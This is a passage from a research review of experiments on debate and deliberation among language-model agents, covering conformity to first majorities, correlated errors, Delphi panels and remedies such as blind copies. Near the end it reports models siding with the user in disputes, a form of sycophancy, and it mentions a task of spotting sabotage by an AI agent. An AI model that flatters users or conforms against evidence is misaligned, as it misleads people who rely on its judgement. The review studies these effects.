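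These gains are modest, but FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* puts the cost of the revision at only a few dollars per benchmark run, against a few thousand for the agents' research. As in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the reviewer could compare each forecast with others that came from separate research. The reviewer also applied a constraint that is looser than logical consistency and can show which number looks wrong, as in the case of Austria. But FutureSearch's analysis has no condition in which the reviewer saw each forecast alone, so some of the improvement may come simply from a second opinion.

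The shared view makes repeated estimates less independent. FutureSearch advises customers in *World Modeling*, its documentation for the feature, to switch it off when they run the same question several times, because otherwise later runs are "pulled toward earlier ones". Averaging ten runs improved GPT-5.1's forecasts because the runs made partly different mistakes, and runs that start from one another's answers will have more mistakes in common.

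## Measurements of debates among language models, round by round

In a debate, a model sees its peers' answers as well as its own, so each model could be anchored to its own first answer, or the group could be anchored to its first majority answer. A model in the minority would keep its answer in the first case and give it up in the second.

### Debate compared with private reflection

Batra and colleagues ran the most detailed measurements, using a set of 2,400 questions they call MAD Bench. A third of the questions concern knowledge and reasoning, a third moral judgement, and a third safety, such as whether to refuse a request. Of the 2,400 questions, 1,700 have a reference answer. For the other 700, such as whether legislators should face term limits, the researchers can measure only whether agents changed their positions.

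Each debate used three copies of one small open model and lasted three rounds, or twelve on a subset of 600 questions. The reflection control, in which the copies can't see one another's answers, ran for the same number of rounds. In the table, a question is contested if the three first answers were not all the same.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions unanimous after twelve rounds of debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
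| The same after twelve rounds of reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy after three rounds of debate, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers after three rounds, debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| First majority kept, when a 2–1 split became unanimous | 76% | 73% | 83% |

Debate produced far more agreement than reflection did, but it was hardly more accurate than voting. Llama's gain of half a point could be due to chance. These small gains are close to what the neutral model in *Debate or Vote* predicts. The accuracy figures exclude questions where any agent's answer was unreadable. Including those questions makes debate appear to gain about three points, but only because unreadable answers are most common in the first round and count against the vote.

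Agreement on wrong answers grew in all three models. Llama's groups were unanimously wrong on 11.8% of questions after reflection and on 19.2% after debate. Since accuracy barely changed, the increase mainly harms people who treat unanimity as a sign that an answer is right.

Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as an effective number of voters:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

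Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. Three agents whose errors are unrelated count as three voters, and three that are always right or wrong together count as one. On contested questions, debating groups had fallen to 1.02–1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70–2.10 under reflection.

A panel that pooled its knowledge perfectly would also end up with one effective voter, because its members would always agree. The number of effective voters therefore measures how strongly the members' agreement confirms their answer, and a low number doesn't show that the answer got worse.

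### What became of the first majority

An answer that starts with two supporters out of three should often win by chance, so the 73–83% in the table should be compared with the result of random copying. If each agent copied one of the group's three current answers at random in every round, possibly its own, 73% of the groups that were unanimous after three rounds would have settled on the answer that started with two supporters. Llama's figure is also 73%, and the difference for Qwen, at 76%, is well within the margin of error. Only Gemma's groups kept their first majority more often than random copying would explain.

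The agents were probably not copying at random. For Qwen and Gemma, the first majority won about as often in groups that ended up right as in groups that ended up wrong, so groups that overturned their majority were about as likely to be right as groups that kept it. For Llama, the first majority lost in 36% of the groups that ended up right and 20% of those that ended up wrong, so groups that overturned it were more likely to be right.

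The best evidence that a first majority influences a group's final answer comes from cases where that majority was wrong. With both Qwen and Llama, debate ended with all three agents agreeing on the majority's wrong answer in 76% of these cases. When agents reflected without reading one another's answers, this happened in 54% of cases for Qwen and 43% for Llama, so much of the persistence comes from the models drawing on the same knowledge again. Reading one another's answers added 22 percentage points for Qwen and 33 for Llama.

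A vote on the first answers would also have been wrong on every one of those questions, but debate removed the dissent that might have led someone to check the answers.

### When keeping the majority is reasonable

A first majority is an anchor only if it sways the group more than it should as evidence, and majorities provide a good deal of evidence. Suppose three equally accurate agents with unrelated errors split 2–1 on a question with two possible answers. One vote on each side cancels out, so the majority is right exactly as often as a single agent. If each agent is right 70% of the time, the majority has a 70% chance of being right, and the dissenter should switch. Copies of one model share many mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence, but it is still usually some evidence.

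In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, seven different models judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct. Before any debate, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 splits and 85.5% of the rest. If a group overturned, at random, a quarter of the majorities that were right 65% of the time, it would be right only 57.5% of the time. Overturning majorities helps only if the group can tell which ones are wrong.

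There is some evidence that groups are more likely to correct a wrong first majority than to abandon a right one. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tracked first majorities through debates on six sets of questions. They report that about 91% of right majorities led to a right final answer, while about 66% of wrong ones led to a wrong final answer. If groups simply kept their first majority answer, the two percentages would be the same.

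The results varied widely by subject. On ethics questions, 89% of wrong majorities stayed wrong and 17% of right ones were lost, so debate did more harm than good. On medical questions, 61% of wrong majorities recovered. Pitre and colleagues had no reflection control, so some of these changes might have occurred without any discussion. Some of their agents could also look things up, which cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference. New evidence seems to correct a group more reliably than adding agents does.

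### How quickly disagreement disappears

Most of the convergence happens as soon as agents read one another's responses. In the twelve-round debates, 90% of Qwen's groups, 88% of Gemma's and 70% of Llama's made no changes after the first round.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* found the same with a more varied panel of seven judges, each from a different company. Unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, then to 98.6% after the second and 99.3% after the third. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Before the debate, at least one judge dissented in 16 of the panel's 24 errors. After three rounds, the panel made 22 errors, all unanimous.

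In a control from that study, the judges saw no peers and were only asked to take a second careful look. Unanimity still rose from 43.2% to 83.6%, about four fifths of the rise that debate produced on the same pieces of code. In the experiment by Batra and colleagues, however, nearly two thirds of contested groups remained divided after reflection.

Several differences could explain this. The judges had only two possible verdicts and had to state theirs on the first line, so a request to look again may have corrected hasty first verdicts. They also ran at a setting that removes most randomness from a model's answers, while Batra and colleagues preserved that randomness, which keeps agents from settling. Finally, the study dropped any piece of code on which a judge's response was unreadable. Close splits made up 31.1% of the code dropped in the first round of debate and 3.7% of what remained,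 so the panel's remaining disagreements were easier to resolve.

In the debate, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority of the judge's peers. This may not reflect conformity, because if most panels become unanimous without contact, most changes made without contact probably go towards the majority too. In another control, the judges saw random verdicts attributed to their peers, and 89.5% of changes followed the random majority. This is weaker evidence of conformity than it seems, because judges who changed to "correct" for their own reasons would usually have been counted as following the majority. Each random verdict read "correct" with a probability of 0.82, so about 99% of the displayed majorities, leaving out ties, would have read "correct".

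Unanimity rose a little less with random verdicts than with no peers, so the random verdicts did have some effect. Real verdicts without reasoning produced 91.5% of the rise seen in full debate. Showing the reasoning too added only 4.3 percentage points to unanimity, though the judges saw at most the first 400 characters of each peer's explanation.

### Answers that change on reading

Batra and colleagues tested at what point in a round an agent changes its answer. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed everything the agent had written in that round, and made it answer immediately. For Qwen, this forced answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of the changes made in debate and 22.3% of those made in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

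In many cases, the agent was ready to give its new answer before writing any of the reasoning that supposedly led to it. Agents that kept their answer gave that answer 97–99% of the time when forced to answer at the same point, so the forced answers did not just reflect a bias towards changing. A debate's transcript is therefore poor evidence of why an agent changed its answer.

Part of the gap between debate and reflection arises because an agent that changes its answer in a debate usually adopts one it has just read, while an agent reflecting alone has to work out a new one. An early change in a debate may still be thoughtful, because the agent has read its peers' arguments by then. In Qwen, peers' reasoning without the final answer line moved the agent's preference about twice as far as the answer line alone. However, the reasoning often makes the answer obvious anyway, so the effect of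 the reasoning is hard to separate from the effect of the answer.

### Whether agents hold on to their own answers

In a debate prompt, each agent sees its own previous response and its peers' responses under separate labels. Batra and colleagues swapped the text under the agent's own label with that of a disagreeing peer, without changing a word of either. They measured the effect on

margin = log p(peer's answer) − log p(own answer),

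where p is the probability the agent gives to an answer when it has to respond immediately. Labelling a text as the agent's own shifted the margin towards that text by 0.75 for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma. This means the label multiplied the odds of the answer it was attached to by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. Moving a text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that an agent gives extra weight to whatever it takes to be its own answer. It also fits the jump in conformity that Ni and Zou saw when they hid Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it.

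However, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), the team behind *Debate or Vote*, found the opposite in *When Identity Skews Debate*. They ran debates in which each agent read the answer of one peer, a copy of the same model. Because both answers come from the same model, an agent that ignores who gave them should, on average, choose its own earlier answer as often as its peer's. When labels in the prompt showed whose answer was whose, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer on 80.0% of the medical questions where the two disagreed and kept its own on 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Labels shifted agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which with labels kept its own answer on 53.5% of disputed school maths problems and adopted its peer's on 23.3%.

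Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B and got opposite results, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Batra and colleagues measured the agent's preference before it wrote anything, while Choi and colleagues counted the answers that agents gave after writing out their reasoning. Choi and colleagues' unlabelled prompts also differed in wording from the labelled ones, whereas a swap keeps all the same words. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

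Even if the label does bias agents toward their own answers, the bias is too weak to keep most debates from settling. After twelve rounds, 94–99% of the groups that started divided had become unanimous, which requires at least one agent to abandon its first answer. The data therefore support the view that groups are anchored to their first majority more clearly than the view that agents are anchored to their own first answers. Both can be true, since agents in the majority may be keeping their own answers while the dissenter gives in. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to plant different first majorities on the same question and check whether the final answer changes with them.

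### Debates that turn right answers wrong

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) combined three older models of very different ability, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, into ten groups of three. After two rounds of debate, all ten groups were 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points less accurate on common-sense questions than a vote on their first answers. Results on the other two question sets were mixed. On a broad test of academic knowledge, a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, while the group with one of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. The group with three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by less than a point on every set.

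Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, as one would expect if agents follow the majority. But agents are also more likely to be unsure of an answer that no other agent shares, and might have changed it anyway. Models that revise alone also change right answers to wrong ones, and Wynn and colleagues had no reflection control to measure this effect. Telling the agents that they would be scored only on correctness did not significantly reduce the harmful changes.

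The results may be consistent with the small gains that Batra and colleagues measured. When most agents in a group use a weak model, the first majority is often wrong, and an agent that follows it becomes less accurate. Following the majority does little harm among three copies of a stronger model.

### Conformity benchmarks

Scripting the other agents' answers controls what a model reads before it responds. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. The model under test always answers last, after six scripted agents who all give the same answer. The model has not answered the question before, so the benchmark measures only the group's influence.

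The conformity rate is the share of questions that a model got right alone but wrong after hearing the group. In the simplest condition, the peers give a wrong answer to a single question. In the "trust" condition, they answer a series of questions correctly and then get the last one wrong. In the "doubt" condition, they answer the series wrong and then get the last one right.

| Conformity rate | Wrong answer | Trust | Doubt |
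|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The last column doesn't measure conformity in the ordinary sense, because the group's current answer is correct in that condition and a model that gets the question wrong has failed to follow it. Errors in the trust condition may also be partly reasonable, since earlier answers that a model can recognise as correct are evidence for the next one. The first column is the cleanest measure of conformity, though some of its errors would have occurred if the model had simply answered the question a second time.

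Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority without changing the number of peers. In the doubt condition, Llama 3 70B's rate fell from 69.9% with six agreeing peers to 32.6% with three. Larger models were generally more independent. Of the questions it initially got right, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 also got 19.6% right in both the trust and doubt conditions, compared with 57.6% for the 72-billion-parameter version. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates themselves are weak evidence about current systems.

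### Stated relationships between agents

How strongly a group influences its members also depends on what the agents have been told about one another. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, changed only the agents' instructions, adding a description of the relationships between them. The description covered how favourably the agents regarded one another, how far they trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's opinions. The relationships could be positive, negative or mixed.

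The largest reported shift occurred in a team of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B answering 1,000 difficult academic questions. The description concerned how the models responded to one another's opinions. Each percentage in the table is a share of the questions on which the team began with the pattern named, and outcomes are after two rounds of revision.

| | All relationships negative | All relationships positive |
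|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement, ending unanimous | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| Any disagreement, ending unanimous and wrong | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Wrong 2–1 majority, ending unanimous and right | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Right 2–1 majority, ending unanimous and wrong | 2.8% | 1.9% |

Positive relationships more than doubled the rate of agreement, but the share of unanimous answers that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. Because agreement rose so much, the share of disputed questions that received a correct unanimous answer still increased, from about 23% to about 45%.

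The last two rows hardly changed with the stated relationship, so friendlier agents were about as likely as the others to correct a wrong majority or abandon a right one. The additional agreement must have come mostly from dissenters joining an existing majority, or from groups whose three first answers all differed.

This was an extreme case. In a second team, of three small GPT models, agreement rose with positive relationships in only one of six comparisons on questions with right answers. Across both teams, positive relationships gave lower accuracy than no description in 10 of 12 comparisons. Describing every relationship as neutral lowered accuracy in all 12, so part of the effect comes from mentioning relationships at all.

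## Tests of independent first rounds with language models

Most debates among language models begin with an independent first round, in which every agent answers before seeing anyone else's answer. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), for example, the agents write their first-round answers once, and every version of the discussion starts from those answers. This is a good way to compare discussions, but it can't show what the independent round contributes, because every version has one.

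To measure what an independent first round contributes, researchers have to leave it out, for instance by having agents speak in turn or work from one agent's draft. They can also compare a full debate's result with a vote or an average of the first answers, which shows whether the group should have stopped after the first round.

### Agents that speak in turn

When agents speak in turn, only the first speaker answers without seeing another agent's answer. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested how much influence this gives the first speaker. Each debate lasted four rounds and had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The stronger model spoke either first or last in every round. The experiment covered ten model pairings and 798 multiple-choice questions.

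Influence was measured on the questions where the two models had disagreed when working alone and the debate ended with one of those two answers. On these questions, the group settled on the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Across all questions, the groups were right 68.8% of the time when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

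Speaking order clearly matters here, but part of the 21-point difference may come from how many times a model had read an opposing answer before it spoke. A stronger model that speaks last has often just read the same opposing answer twice, whereas the first weaker model to follow a stronger one has read only one.

The experiment also doesn't show that an independent first round would have been better, because no group had one. A plain vote on independent answers would probably have done much worse. The models ran with almost no randomness, so the two copies of the weaker model would usually have agreed and outvoted the stronger one, and the weaker models were right only 41.3% of the time on their own.

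Xu and colleagues then tried to restore the influence of a stronger model that spoke last. Telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. When they also told the weaker models to be more agreeable, the stronger model's influence rose further but accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so the weaker models must have been contributing something useful.

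*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found a shorter-lived effect of speaking order. A neutral agent, a Republican and a Democrat debated abortion, climate change and gun violence in all six possible orders. In the early rounds, all the agents' attitudes were further right if the Republican had spoken first and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, who had spoken first made little difference. These agents had assigned political identities to return to, much like the people in the earlier mathematical example who kept giving weight to their private estimates. An agent answering an exam question may have nothing comparable.

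The order in which models see answers can still matter after an independent first round. Xu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who rearranged independently written answers within the prompt and found that later ones had more influence. Batra and colleagues found almost no effect of position in their debates, so the effect probably varies by model or prompt. Shuffling the answers for each model is an easy way to keep the same answer from always coming last.

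### Agents that work from one draft

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of independent drafting in *Voting or Consensus?*. In their standard debates, three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with a different expert role, discussed a question in turn. The researchers noticed that the later agents often improved the first agent's answer instead of proposing their own. In a variant called All-Agents Drafting, every agent wrote its own solution before the discussion began.

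Another variant, Collective Improvement, also began with independent drafts. The agents then saw one another's solutions from the previous turn, but they sent no messages and had no speaking order, and they voted at the end. Kaesberg and colleagues tested both variants on StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The researchers also tried telling agents to be more critical, and letting them share their reasoning but not their final solutions.

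| | Change in accuracy (points) | Similarity of final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | – | 0.888 |
| All-Agents Drafting | +3.3 | 0.870 |
| Collective Improvement | +7.4 | 0.845 |
| Agents told to be critical | +1.1 | 0.843 |
| Reasoning shared without solutions | −6.4 | 0.916 |

The 3.3-point gain is the best available estimate of what independent drafts add, because the discussion afterwards was the same. Collective Improvement produced a larger gain, but it used independent drafts and also removed messages and turns, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

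Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers. But critical agents gave answers just as varied as those in Collective Improvement and gained only a point, so variety alone isn't enough to produce the gains. When agents shared their reasoning but not their solutions, their answers became more alike and less accurate, although this method was meant to keep them from simply agreeing with one another's conclusions.

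All of these figures come from one small model and one set of questions, with three runs per condition. Accuracy was between 52% and 66%, on questions where guessing would get about half right. The reported average accuracies for standard debate and All-Agents Drafting, 58.3% and 62.8%, imply a gain of 4.5 points, not 3.3. With the larger Llama 3 70B, debate rarely beat a single agent reasoning step by step, so there may be less to gain from improving debates among stronger models.

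### Stopping after the first round

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether exchanging views improves on independent forecasts. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The members of each group of three first made independent forecasts. Each member then read all three forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, and made a new forecast. The group's forecast in each round was the median of its members' forecasts.

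Some groups had one of each model, and others had three copies of one model. Group members received either the same background information or different pieces of it. Schneider and Schramm scored the forecasts by log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event occurs and 1.20 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

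| Log loss | Independent | After the exchange | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The exchange improved the mixed groups' forecasts by about 4% and didn't help copies of one model. The evidence is fairly weak, because only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not be after adjusting for four tests. Schneider and Schramm had expected the groups with different information to gain the most by pooling it. Those groups didn't, but the information hadn't significantly improved the models' independent forecasts either, so there was probably little worth pooling.

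Every group began with an independent round, so the study didn't test whether that round helped. It also had no reflection control, in which models reconsider their forecasts without reading any others. The groups made up of copies of one model partly make up for this, because they had the same second turn and also read three forecasts. They didn't improve, so a second look alone probably doesn't explain the gain in the mixed groups.

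Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found the same pattern with a longer discussion. Their procedure was similar to that of the experiment Navajas had led with the audience in Buenos Aires. Three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, first answered alone. They then exchanged messages of about seven words, speaking in random order, until they agreed or had completed ten rounds.

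The four tasks were estimating the number of plastic disks in a photographed jar, judging conference papers, spotting sabotage by an AI agent, and forecasting the 2026 football World Cup. In all four, the answers the groups agreed on were more accurate than the averages of their members' first answers. For the jars, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Showing the models one another's estimates without letting them talk also helped, but less than discussion did. The researchers also tried groups of copies of the same model on two of the tasks, and those groups gained nothing.

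However, in three of the four tasks, the average of a single model's first answers beat the mixed groups. Google's model did best on the jar and football tasks, and Anthropic's did best at judging papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that a mixed group is still useful because nobody knows in advance which model will be best at a new task. The result also suggests that the gain may have come simply from discussion moving the weaker models towards the strongest one.

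Debate sometimes makes copies of one model more accurate. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), copies of Qwen3-32B debated 200 questions, and the accuracy of their majority answer rose from 36.5% before debate to 51.0% after it. The researchers added this model after their main analysis. Its first answers were mostly wrong, so there were more errors to correct than in most of the other experiments.

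### Delphi panels of language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replace both the experts and the organiser of a Delphi study with language models. Five copies of one model each receive a persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. They read the same briefing and independently give an estimate with reasons. Another instance, the mediator, writes an anonymous summary with the statistics and the main arguments for higher and lower values. The panellists read the summary and revise their estimates, and the panel's answer is the mean or median of the revised estimates.

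To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores for AI agents. Each panel saw some of the scores and estimated a missing one. Panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the mean of the other agents' scores.

These are good results, but the panels in this test gave only one round of estimates. The test therefore supports the independent first round but doesn't show whether revision improves the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz ran the full two-round procedure only on questions without known answers, such as how much AI would help ransomware attackers, and compared the results with those of human experts.

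The second round brought the estimates within each panel closer together. On the ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 in the second. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 in the second, which is expected because each panel ran on one model and never saw the other panel's estimates. Someone who looked only at the final spread within one panel would be far too confident, so Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

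The spread of the human experts' estimates also shrank between rounds, by about 25%, compared with about 60% for the Opus panel and 20% for the GPT-5.1 panel, whose members had differed little to begin with. The Opus panellists mentioned the panel's mean or feedback in half of all their written reasons, and the human experts in 0.6% of theirs. Since there was no feedback in the first round, nearly all of the Opus panellists' second-round reasons must have mentioned it.

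This convergence can do harm, as a question about ransom payments shows. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among them is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. But the wording was ambiguous, and in each of the two model panels, four of the five panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

The fifth panellist in the Opus panel first estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported in its summary that one expert was notably higher, this panellist cut its estimate to $275,000, saying it had been "an outlier on the high side". Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly pointed out that the others had probably mixed in the chance of payment. The independent round had preserved the intended reading in both panels, but revision largely removed it from the Opus panel.

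Rewording the question solved the problem, and every panellist's first estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. This is a single case, but it matters because a Delphi study should protect a lone expert who has understood the question correctly.

### Keeping the first answers in the final decision

If revision can discard good first answers, one option is to skip revision. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 30 times in separate conversations, so that no answer could anchor another, and took the median. One question was how many marbles fit in a measuring cup.

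| Average error, as a share of the true value | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 answers | 49% | 100% |
| Most common of 30 answers | 107% | 107% |
| Mean of 30 answers | 312% | 129% |
| One answer without randomness | 655% | 104% |

The median was the best choice for all ten models tested on these questions, though for GPT-4 the advantage was small. A few wild guesses have little effect on a median, but taking the median can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. When Chuang and colleagues had models predict the 2024 US presidential election state by state, the medians still favoured the Democrats overall. They tested fairly old models and didn't compare medians with debate.

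Another option is to let the agents debate but also count their first answers. In *FREE-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) give every first answer 20 points. In each round of debate, an answer gains 20 points if an agent keeps it and 30 if an agent switches to it, and loses 25 if an agent abandons it. They halve these amounts in the first round and divide them by three in the second, because agents become more likely to conform as a debate goes on.

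Suppose three of four agents start with answer A and one with B, and one agent then switches from A to B. A final vote would be tied, but under this scheme A has 60 − 12.5 + 10 + 10 = 67.5 points and B has 20 + 15 + 10 = 45, so A, the first majority's answer, wins.

After one round of debate, this scoring was right on 61.4% of questions, compared with 54.1% for a vote on the final answers. When the prompt also warned agents against following the majority, the figures were 64.4% and 55.7%. So most of the improvement came from the scoring and only a little from the warning.

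Cui and colleagues didn't compare the scoring with a plain vote on the first answers, so they can't show that the debate added anything. Most of their groups had four agents, which makes ties common, and some of the gain may come from breaking ties sensibly. Most of the question sets had only 80 questions. The scheme also treats a change of answer as a sign of improvement, although the agents that Wynn and colleagues studied changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

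### Why separate first answers share mistakes

All these procedures depend on first answers that make different mistakes, which keeping agents apart doesn't guarantee. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the general form of the formula for effective voters:

effective answers = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The result can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many answers there are. With a correlation of 0.3, eight answers are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that figure above 3.3.

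*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured these correlations on Fermi estimates, which are rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers scatter randomly around a typical value, with a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03 from one answer to the next. But the typical value is wrong, and every answer shares that error. Asking more often averages out the scatter but not the shared error.

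Different models share many errors too. *SynthAVE* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this for models acting as judges, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured it for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions.

| Correlation between errors | Same model or family | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.73–0.91 | 0.37–0.60 |
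| Labels for products in online shops (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Judging which of two answers is better (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.36–0.39 | 0.24 |
| Forecasts (Spiro) | – | 0.74–0.82 |

On three of the four sets of Fermi estimates, the correlation was about 0.9 within a model and 0.6 between models. At those correlations, three copies of one model provide about as much information as 1.1 independent answers, and three different models about as much as 1.4. This may be why copies usually gain little from reading one another's first answers and even mixed groups gain only modestly.

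The rows aren't directly comparable, because judges are either right or wrong, while a Fermi estimate can be wrong by any amount. Spiro's correlations also include luck, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast look wrong in the same direction. Two ideal forecasters who always gave the same probabilities would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any bias. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so the models seem more alike than people are, but luck probably accounts for part of their 0.77 average.

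Shared errors make a panel of model judges worth far fewer independent judges than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

Changing the prompt doesn't seem to work well as a way to make copies of a model differ. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that giving each attempt at a maths problem a different strategy did not improve the vote. In the Delphi panels, replacing the five experts with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's estimates by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average. *SynthAVE* found that adding a model from another family helped more than adding another prompt. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, neither model family nor prompt style explained which judges shared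 errors, so choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

Shared errors can also make a majority vote wrong even when some models in the group answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the right option on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

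## Tests of hiding earlier estimates and of other remedies

When a model revises its answer, the software can hide the model's own earlier answer, the group's running result (such as a vote count or an average), or an outside forecast from people or a market. These remedies differ because a model's own answer mostly reflects information the model already has, whereas a market price may reflect a good deal of information it lacks.

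### Telling a model to ignore something

A simpler remedy is to leave the information in the prompt and tell the model to disregard it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor tested this with race and gender. They wrote 65 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each had eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and a ninth that mentioned neither. They measured how far, in log-odds of "yes", a model's answers to the eight versions were from its answer to the ninth.

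| Average distance from the blind answer | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Shown the full text, then a redacted one to judge alone | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Most of them made the models favour particular groups less on average, but they also changed the answers in other ways, for instance by making Qwen more likely to say yes. A model that never sees the information can just answer, but to obey such an instruction, a model that has seen it must work out what it would have said without it, and these two models were bad at that.

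Christian and Mazor then showed each model the answer that a fresh copy of it had given to a correctly redacted prompt. The models mostly adopted that answer. Their answers were then closer to the blind answers than when they received no instruction, and the significant group biases disappeared. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy, they consulted one in at most 35% of cases.

Biasing information can still sway a model that also sees the blind answer. In a second experiment, the models judged 60 disputes in which the user was one of the parties. They followed their blind copy's verdict about four times in five, but more often when that verdict favoured the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to side with the user just because the user was asking made it favour the other party.

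The experiments tested two fairly old models, and neither had to ignore a number. The hidden details should not have affected the answer, so the blind answer was correct by definition. An earlier estimate, however, usually carries some information, so an answer given without it may be worse. The experiments therefore show that removing a number prevents it from influencing the answer, but not whether the resulting answer is more accurate.

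### Checking a draft without rereading it

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) hid a model's draft from it for only part of the process, because a model can't check a draft that it never sees. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers those questions and then revises. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft, then sees the draft again for the final revision. In their example, the model included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

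They tested this with Llama 65B, on about 55 questions of each type that asked for lists.

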